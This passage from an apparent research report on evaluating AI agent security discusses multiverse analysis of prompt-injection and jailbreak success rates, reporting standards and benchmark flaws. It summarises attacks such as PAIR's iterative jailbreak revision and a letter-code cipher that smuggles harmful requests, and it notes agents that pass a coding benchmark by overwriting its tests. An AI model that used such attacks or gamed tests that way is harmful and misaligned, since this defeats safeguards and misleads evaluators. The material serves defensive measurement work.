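Vaccaro ran 2,430 configurations of an experiment on whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. In some configurations the models showed the reverse of the human bias, and in others they showed a stronger bias than people usually have.

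In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested attacks, though on chat models without tools. They ran every combination of a few attack settings and published the success rates, so their data is useful for showing how to read a grid of results.

### A grid for one security claim

Suppose a developer claims that model A resists prompt injection better than model B. A multiverse analysis of that claim could use these settings:

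| Setting | Options | Needs new runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Three in common use | Yes |
| System prompt | The product's standard prompt, with or without a warning about injections | Yes |
| Tool order | Two random orders with published keys | Yes |
| Safeguard | A classifier on tool results, on or off | Yes |
| Attempt budget | 1, 5 or 10 per scenario | No |
| Success criterion | The agent calls the attacker's tool; calls it with the right arguments; causes the intended harm | No |

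The first four settings give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 sets of runs for each model. The team can score each set in 3 × 3 = 9 ways from the same logs, which gives 216 results per model and 216 matched comparisons between the two models.

Bounite and Iklassov's figures for Agent Security Bench (ASB) work out to 0.5 to 2.4 hours of GPU time per 400-case run, so 24 runs would take about 12 to 58 hours per model. But a standard ASB run tries each case only once, so its log can't be used to calculate an ASR at 10. The team could test 40 cases ten times each in the same GPU time, while testing all 400 ten times each would take roughly 120 to 580 hours. If the true ASR at 10 is 50%, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points with 40 cases and 5 with 400.

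### When re-scoring fails

A team can re-score a log under a different budget or success criterion only if the attempts would have been the same. An adaptive attacker would often have made different ones. If the scorer had required a completed bank transfer instead of an attempted one, the attacker would have kept revising attacks that the log records as finished, so a new criterion requires a new campaign. The first five attempts from a budget of ten still give a valid result for a budget of five, provided the attacker did not plan around having ten.

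Stopping at the first success can also invalidate re-scoring. Suppose the team stops when the agent first calls the attacker's tool. On the third attempt, the agent calls it with the wrong arguments, so the run ends. Under a stricter criterion that requires the correct arguments, the scenario counts as secure, even though attempts four to ten might have succeeded. The team can avoid this by running all ten attempts. If the attacks are fixed, it can save money by stopping only when an attempt meets the strictest criterion, because that attempt also meets the looser ones.

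Incomplete logs cause simpler problems. If a harness saves only tool names, nobody can check the arguments later, and if it discards the environment's final state, nobody can check for harm. If a safeguard ends the run when it blocks a call, the log can't show what the agent would have done next. Pilditch and colleagues advise keeping the transcripts, configuration, judge settings, analysis code and stored results, along with software and model versions where available. They warn that rerunning a judge may produce different labels, so the original verdicts are worth saving too.

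### Reading the results

One of the attacks that Maple and colleagues tested, PAIR, uses a language model to write a jailbreak and revise it after seeing the target's response. They combined three persuasion styles with one, two or three rounds, using 100 harmful requests. Each cell shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Mistral-7B, then for Qwen3-0.6B.

| Style | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
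|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19% / 28% | 42% / 53% | 53% / 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% / 31% | 31% / 56% | 55% / 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 24% / 35% | 47% / 61% | 69% / 75% |

The ASR ranges from 17% to 69% for Mistral, with a median of 42%, and from 28% to 75% for Qwen, with a median of 56%. The rates depend heavily on the configuration, but with matched settings Mistral has the lower ASR in all nine cells, by 6 to 25 points. Someone who compared Mistral's highest rate with Qwen's lowest would wrongly conclude that Qwen is much safer.

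To find out which setting matters most, the analyst averages the results for each option of a setting and compares the spread of those averages with the spread of all the results:

share explained by a setting = variance of its option averages / variance of all results

This formula works for a complete grid in which each combination appears once. For Mistral, the number of rounds explains 88% of the variance and the style explains 9%. The remaining 3% comes from noise and from particular pairings of style and rounds. These shares depend on which options the grid includes. Without the one-round column, the share explained by rounds falls to 65%.

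A setting can also have large effects that cancel out in the averages. In Gringras's data, the choice of framework explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the benchmark. But on the sycophancy questions, a framework that splits each task among several workers lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Analysts should calculate each setting's effect on each model separately, as well as its overall share of the variance.

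Part of any range is noise. If all 24 sets had a true ASR of 20% and each used 400 fresh, independent cases, the highest and lowest results would still differ by about 8 points on average. Rerunning a few sets unchanged would show how much of the observed range is noise.

The share of configurations in which A beats B is not the probability that A is safer. If A wins 180 of 216 comparisons, it does not have an 83% chance of being safer, because the comparisons come from only 24 pairs of logs and someone chose which options to include. *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, by Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, discusses this mistake as the "illusion of probability". A version of the hurricane test would show how often two equally secure models would produce a count at least this lopsided. The analyst swaps the two models' results in randomly chosen scenarios, making the same swaps in all 24 pairs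 of logs, then counts A's wins again and repeats the process thousands of times.

### Which configurations belong in the grid

Critics object that a multiverse analysis gives every configuration equal weight, although some are more plausible than others. Linde and colleagues respond, drawing on earlier work, that truly interchangeable options belong in the same analysis, while options that answer different questions need separate ones.

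In the design for models A and B, the two random tool orders are interchangeable, but the attack budgets and success criteria are not. ASR at 1 is a different quantity from ASR at 10, and attempted attacks are different from completed ones. A median of all 216 results would therefore mix nine different quantities and would not describe any of them. The team should publish a separate median for each of the nine pairings of budget and criterion, and preferably split each by whether the safeguard was on. All 216 comparisons are still relevant to the claim that A is more secure than B, because a claim this general should hold for every budget and criterion.

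The frameworks are harder to classify. Three popular frameworks may be interchangeable for someone choosing a model before building a product, but if a company already uses one of them, the other two are irrelevant to it.

A developer whose model does badly could also lower the median by including configurations in which the attack has little chance of working. Maple and colleagues' second attack shows how large this effect can be, though nothing suggests they intended it. The attack teaches the model a letter code through examples and then sends the harmful request in that code. The researchers varied how many of the 26 letters stay unchanged and how many examples the model is given, which produced 36 variants.

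On Mistral-7B, the six variants that left all 26 letters unchanged had an average ASR of 66%, and the other 30 averaged 6%. The average for all 36 was 16%. Maple and colleagues propose a measure of how unrepresentative an attack's best result is:

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

The measure is 0.19 for the six variants alone and 0.80 for the full set, so adding weak variants raises the measure and lowers the mean. It is also debatable whether those six belong in the set, because a request with every letter unchanged is not really in code.

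Researchers can also make a fragile result look stable by adding many nearly identical configurations, so more combinations are not necessarily better. Linde and colleagues cite a political science analysis with 3.6 billion combinations and a critic's complaint that most of them were inferior. They recommend registering the grid in advance and asking independent experts to remove indefensible options. For agents, a sensible rule would be to include only options that real products or earlier published tests have used, and to exclude any configuration in which the agent fails most harmless tasks.

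These rules won't end every dispute. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same surveys of teenagers' technology use. Because the teams disagreed about which analyses to include, one concluded that any link with well-being was small and the other that it was substantial for girls who use social media. Rohrer and colleagues find the method useful for criticising a result and for showing that it could have come out differently. They are more doubtful about using it to settle a question, and they warn that the sheer number of analyses can create false certainty. The same caution applies to agent security, where a grid is better for exposing a fragile claim than for certifying that a model is safe.

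### Average or worst case

An average can mislead when an attacker is free to pick the configuration that works best. As with the order of tools, how to summarise a setting depends on who controls it. The attacker usually controls the wording of the attack and often the number of attempts, so the team should report the worst result over those options. The defender controls the framework, the system prompt and the safeguards. A customer needs the result for the configuration they will use, while a vendor promising security in any framework should report the worst one. The team can average over anything that nobody chooses, such as rounding errors. For a defender's configuration d, the rate to report is:

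highest value, over the attacker's options, of (ASR for d, averaged over noise)

The worst case depends on how many chances an attacker has. With only one, the attacker must commit to a single variant, so the worst case is the success rate of the strongest variant. If the attacker has enough chances to try every variant, it is the share of requests on which at least one succeeds, which Maple and colleagues call union coverage.

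| Attack and target | Variants | Mean ASR | Best single variant | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 51.6% | 75% | 93% |
| Letter code, Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Letter code, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Letter code, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, PAIR is more than twice as effective as the letter code by the mean, but the letter code is more effective by both other measures. A defender who prioritised threats by their mean would wrongly put PAIR first.

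A weakness of union coverage is that trying 36 variants also gives the attacker 36 attempts. Some requests might have succeeded if the attacker had repeated one variant 36 times. Maple and colleagues generated one response per request for each letter-code variant, so their data can't separate the effect of changing the variant from the effect of repetition. Nguyen and colleagues recommend comparing an attack with unmodified requests that get the same number of responses, which would show how much repetition alone achieves.

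The highest of several noisy results also tends to overstate the true worst case, just as the lowest of eight runs makes a safeguard look better than it is. To correct for this, the team can use half of the scenarios to identify the strongest attack, then report that attack's success rate on the other half.

### The cost for frontier models

The design for models A and B needs 9,600 rollouts per model if each set has 400. That is close to the 8,000 attempts in Gray Swan's coding test of Claude Fable 5.1, which all used one configuration. A developer that can run such a test could probably run the grid too. But the grid would have ten attempts per scenario instead of 200, so it would provide less evidence about a persistent attacker. Bell and colleagues add that researchers already do some of this computation through trial and error. Their whole project used 1,138 hours of GPU time, which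 cost about $775.

Outside researchers who pay for access to a frontier model may need to run fewer configurations. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset when the full set is too large, and Linde and colleagues suggest focusing on the few choices most likely to matter. A Gaussian process, which can estimate untested results from tested ones, would suit settings with a natural scale, such as temperature or a limit on reasoning. It would help less with a choice among three frameworks, because one framework's result is a poor predictor of another's.

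The team could also halve the grid by running four of the eight combinations of prompt, tool order and safeguard within each framework, chosen so that every pair of options appears once. This would leave 12 sets of runs per model, but the team could no longer separate the effect of the safeguard from the joint effect of the prompt and tool order. It should still run both models in every framework, because changing the framework reversed the ranking of models in Wu and colleagues' data.

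## Reporting standards and shared test suites

Under a reporting standard, a team can run whatever test it likes, as long as it publishes the settings and counts readers need to interpret the result. This is less demanding than preregistration or multiverse analysis, which change how the team runs its test.

### What papers report now

Shahriar and colleagues reviewed 86 papers on attacks against agents. In 66 of them, the main result was an attack success rate (ASR) or a similar score. Only 19 of those 66 also reported utility under the same attack, and only 14 reported how many tokens or how much time the attack took. Pathade and colleagues found that most papers also omit repeat runs.

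Papers calculate attack success rate (ASR) with different denominators and success conditions, and some never state which they used. WASP, a test suite for web agents, reports an ASR of up to 85.7% for an intermediate stage of the attack but 16.7% for the attacker's complete goal. Two other studies both report an average ASR of 84.30%, although they measured different events in different agents.

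Common test suites would make comparison easier, but few teams use the same ones. The 86 papers used 124 benchmarks or datasets, and 93 of these appear in only one paper. Of the 31 that recur, only four deal specifically with agent security, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) says that many agent security problems still have no standard benchmark or method of adversarial testing.

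*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most papers on defences omit the false positive rate, the share of legitimate behaviour that a defence wrongly flags. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but has a false positive rate of 40%. If a task takes five legitimate actions and the errors are independent, only 8% of tasks would finish without an interruption.

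Publishing code doesn't reliably fill these gaps. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) cites a review of 85 conference papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and had published code or data. Only five of these 18 packages were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba et al., 2026) covered only attack studies with public material, 22 in all, and still found mixed metrics, few adaptive tests of defences and incomplete records of the agent's state during a run.

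### Checking the test itself

A full report is of little use if the test is invalid. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Agentic Benchmark Checklist with three parts. The first covers whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested. The second covers whether a positive score means that the agent completed the task. The third covers reporting, including statistical significance, baselines and known flaws.

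Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their scoring, and none met every reporting requirement. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, and the correct response leaves the booking data unchanged. An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% by overwriting the tests. In OSWorld, by contrast, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks, which lowered one agent's measured success by 28 percentage points.

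Zhu and colleagues designed their checklist for tests of ability, but several items would also suit security tests. One recommends an automatic solver that proves each task is possible. The security equivalent would be a scripted agent that obeys every instruction it reads, since an attack that fails against such an agent can't be working. In the harness that Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 attacks would have given this agent no instruction to obey. However, no item in the checklist covers the attacker's attempt budget or the safeguards around the agent.

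### A card for incidental settings

Bounite and Iklassov propose a one-page card for incidental settings, which have nothing to do with the agent, attack or defence, such as the hash seed and the order of tools. The card lists the seeds, the keys used for shuffling and a hash of the harness code. It also gives the share of verdicts that changed in an identical rerun and with each incidental setting, the share of runs that were inconclusive, and the share of cases in which the agent called a tool.

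An evaluator could still try many keys and publish the best result. To prevent this, Bounite and Iklassov suggest taking the key from a public source of random numbers, or publishing a hash of it before the runs, together with the claim and the planned analysis. They did neither for their own keys, which they drew at random and released afterwards.

The card does not standardize the attacks or the success criterion, so two teams could fill it in correctly and still publish incomparable results if one gave the attacker a single attempt and the other allowed 200.

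### A security grade for agents

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines an overall grade. It is an internet draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft has 55 measures in four groups, and each measure is the share of test cases that the agent passes. A weighted average of the measures gives a score out of 100. The draft rates agents that score at least 80 as low risk if testers found no serious defect, and it requires those that score below 60 to go offline.

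A grade is hard to interpret without its weights, which can change with the type of agent, the industry and other circumstances. Suppose an agent scores 90, 50, 80 and 80 in the four groups. With equal weights it gets 75, which is medium risk, but with weights of 40%, 10%, 25% and 25% it gets 81, which is low risk.

The draft also counts every test case that times out as a failure by the agent, whereas Agent Security Bench (ASB) counts broken runs as failed attacks. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed, 50 fail and 20 time out, the agent resisted 50% of attacks by the draft's rule and 70% by ASB's. Excluding the time-outs gives 62.5%.

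In one of the draft's examples, Han and colleagues tested the agent framework OpenClaw with a commercial model and a smaller local one. On two measures, the commercial model detected the problem and stopped, while the local model continued. OpenClaw received a single score of 0 on each measure, which hides the difference between the two configurations.

### Government guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), of which CAISI is part, has drafted guidance, NIST AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026 and described the practices as voluntary. The first practices are to define the purpose of an evaluation and choose a benchmark that serves it. The draft focuses on what models can do, though NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to robustness. Princeton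 researchers urged NIST to widen that scope in their response, *NIST benchmark reliability*.

A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, covers uncertainty and recommends mixed models, the family of statistical methods that Wu and colleagues used to separate the framework's effect from the model's.

The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming and agent evaluations. For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other guides. Teams that test prompt injection are therefore outside its scope, though they are the main focus of NIST AI 800-2. More specific guidance may follow, since CAISI asked for evidence on agent security in a January Federal Register notice (2026).

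None of these documents is legally binding.

| Document | Status | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Academic proposal | Tests of agents' abilities |
| Bounite and Iklassov's card | Academic proposal | Incidental settings in security tests |
| Han and colleagues' internet draft | Work in progress, informational, expires 6 January 2027 | An overall security grade |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Public draft for voluntary adoption | Automated tests of language models |
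| NAAIMES document | Best-practice guidance | Evaluations other than red-teaming and agent tests |

### A minimum report for one ASR

The example below uses the email assistant from the discussion of preregistration. The results for runs with the classifier on are invented. A campaign is one pass through all 200 scenarios, with up to ten attempts at each.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
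| Main result | ASR at 10: 18.0% (108 of 600 scenario results); 95% interval 13% to 23% | Readers can recalculate a rate from counts |
| One attempt | 4.0% (24 of 600) | Nobody can derive this from the ASR at 10 |
| Repeat runs | Three campaigns: 17%, 18% and 19% | Shows the noise between identical tests |
| Attacker | Adaptive; saw the agent's replies but not its reasoning or the classifier's scores | Attackers with more information do better |
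| Success criterion | Code found the secret in a message delivered to the attacker; a hand check of 100 verdicts found one missed leak | Attempted and completed attacks give different rates |
| Model | Exact version; thinking on; no other model answered | Defaults and fallbacks can change what the test measures |
| Harness | Code version, system prompt, tools and shuffling key attached | Each of these can reverse a ranking |
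| Safeguards | One classifier on tool results | Separates the model's resistance from the product's |
| Exposure | Agent read the planted text in 570 of 600 cases | An agent can't resist an attack it never reads |
| Inconclusive cases | 12 of 600; ASR is 18.4% without them and 20.0% if all had succeeded | Crashes can look like security |
| Utility | User's task completed in 71% of attacked runs and 78 of 100 harmless ones; classifier blocked legitimate content in 4 of the 100 | An idle agent has a low ASR |
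| Cost | 40,000 attacker tokens per scenario; classifier adds 0.3 seconds per tool result | Shows whether the attack and the defence are practical |
| Other tests | Two pilots with 20 scenarios each; no other full test | Readers can judge the risk of selective reporting |

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) shows why reports need to describe the attacker in detail. The most resistant model in its tests, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times and 66% at the largest budget. Attacks were also stronger when the attacker could read the target's reasoning. Malla and Siby publish the exposure rate alongside the ASR, a practice other reports could follow.

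Most of these entries can be copied from the logs. The repeat campaigns, the harmless tasks and the hand check require extra work, and a team that skipped them should say so. An abstract or a press release can give the essentials in one sentence, such as "With the classifier on, an adaptive attacker with ten attempts obtained the secret in 18% of cases."

### One tester for every model

An outside party can also make results comparable by running the same suite on every model, with the same attacks, attempt budget, scorer and treatment of failed runs. Gray Swan does this with its benchmark of replayed attacks. CAISI has also compared models from several developers. According to NIST, it found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models, and more easily tricked into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details.

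An outside tester usually can't see which filters, fallbacks and defaults each developer's server applies, so identical test code doesn't guarantee identical conditions. The tester can ask each developer to declare its safeguards and can report which model answered, but has to rely on the developer for that information.

Shared code also spreads mistakes. When Gray Swan's code left out the thinking parameter, runs of several Claude models were mislabelled at once. The same bug in a private harness would have affected only one team's results.

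A common suite also encourages people to read too much into small differences. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) compared up to 20 top models in pairs on each of ten public AI leaderboards. It checked whether the model with the better average in each pair won on more than 60% of tasks, whether its lead was more than a fifth of the typical variation between tasks, and whether the lead survived removing the fifth of tasks most favourable to that model. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. A security leaderboard that averages over scenarios could have the same weakness, although the leaderboards in the study did not test security. The checks need only the score for each scenario.

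Developers can also tune a model to a test suite they know. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, beginning with models that process both images and text. A sealed set of attacks would apply the same idea to agents. But the developer's staff could read the attacks when they pass through its servers during the test, so the tester would need an agreement about logs or would have to retire each set after use. The tester should also limit how many versions of a model a developer may submit, or publish the results of all of them, because otherwise the developer could report only the best one.

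Scores become outdated as new attacks appear. NIST says one lesson of CAISI's hijacking experiments is that shared test frameworks need to be continuously improved, but each improvement means new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Running a few older models on every new edition would show how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

### A standard harness or the best one for each model

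People who want comparable scores favour one standard harness, so that differences between frameworks can't cause differences between models' scores. The objection is that a standard harness suits some models better than others. For example, Bounite and Iklassov left out four models they tried, including Phi-4-mini and OLMo-3-7B, because they never produced a tool call in the format ASB expects. ASB's scoring would have made all four look perfectly secure.

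Even a harness that works with every model contains debatable choices. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4o clearly refused every harmful request when run alone. It refused 93.3% when the harness placed the user's goal in the system prompt, 73.3% when the harness also had it generate actions over several steps, and 53.3% when the harness added a running record of events. A committee designing a standard harness would have to make each of these choices, and another committee could reasonably choose differently.

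The alternative is to let each developer use the harness that suits its model. That is closer to what customers buy, but it favors developers with more time and money for tuning. A developer can also lower its ASR with a harness that makes the agent refuse or abandon much of its work, a problem that tests of ability don't have. The choice of the best harness therefore has to take utility into account. At a minimum, the security and utility scores should come from the same configuration.

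In Wu and colleagues' results, the ranking of the three models compared earlier in Agent-E and Skyvern 2.0 depends on the choice of harness. GPT-4o comes first if each model uses its better framework and last if all three use Skyvern 2.0. The first ranking suits buyers, who compare finished products, and the second suits researchers studying a new training method, who need to hold the harness fixed. A shared suite could serve both groups by publishing a standard result alongside a result with the developer's harness. Buyers could then see from a large gap between the two that the model's security depends heavily on the software around it.

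### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Detailed reports can help attackers. Nasr and colleagues beat the defence MELON more often when they knew how it worked. But they usually beat it without that knowledge too, so secrecy gave it only limited protection.

Most of the minimum report carries little of this risk. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of repeat runs or the share of crashes. The sensitive parts are working attack texts and details of safeguards. Han and colleagues make a similar distinction in their draft. They forbid testers from publishing newly discovered attack methods directly and urge caution with complete test data, but want every published score to come with a description of the agent, the test environment and the limits of the test.

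For the sensitive parts, a team can publish a hash of its attack file and give the file only to an auditor, who can check that it matches the hash. The team should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, so that outsiders can't confirm guesses about short or predictable attacks. A hash doesn't show whether the attacks were any good, so the auditor also has to read or run them.

Withholding attacks also hurts defenders, because developers who test against weak public attacks may overestimate how safe their agents are. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that few earlier adaptive attacks had reproducible implementations, which made comparison difficult. The public attack it used as a baseline broke 2 of 80 scenarios, and its own attacker broke 6 with 25 queries. A difference that small could be due to chance, and even a clear win over one public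 baseline wouldn't show whether the new attacker beats the strongest unpublished ones.

### Whether checklists change practice

Another objection is that people fill in checklists without changing what they do. The best evidence against this comes from Zhu and colleagues' work on CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents can break into websites. The checklist led the team to two flaws in the benchmark. One attack uses a database's SLEEP command to create a delay, and the scorer counted it as successful if the word SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. This inflated success by 32.5 percentage points. Agents could also directly contact a server that they were supposed to make the website contact, and closing that shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

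Those are large corrections, but they come from one benchmark, and the people who wrote the checklist also applied it. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the errors an ordinary careful review would have found. The team also went beyond filling in the checklist by running mock attacks to answer one of the items.

The evidence from publishing is less encouraging. Baltes and colleagues cite a review in which most code packages met the formal expectation of sharing material but didn't run. Oh points out that researchers still claim state-of-the-art results in more than 30% of abstracts at some major conferences, although they have known for years that leaderboard rankings are fragile. Oh concludes that conferences need to set rules, because individual authors gain nothing by making more modest claims. That is plausible, though the failure of advice doesn't prove that rules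 would work.

A checklist's design probably matters. Baltes and colleagues separate requirements from recommendations, tell reviewers what to look for, and model their form on CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting clinical trials. For agent security, an item that requires a number is harder to fill in without checking than a yes-or-no question. A team can tick "we considered failed runs" without looking at any, but to write "12 of 600 runs failed" it has to count them or invent a figure that an auditor could check against the logs. A conference could measure the form's effect by requiring it for a random half of submissions and comparing how many papers in each half report their attempt budgets, inconclusive runs and utility under attack.
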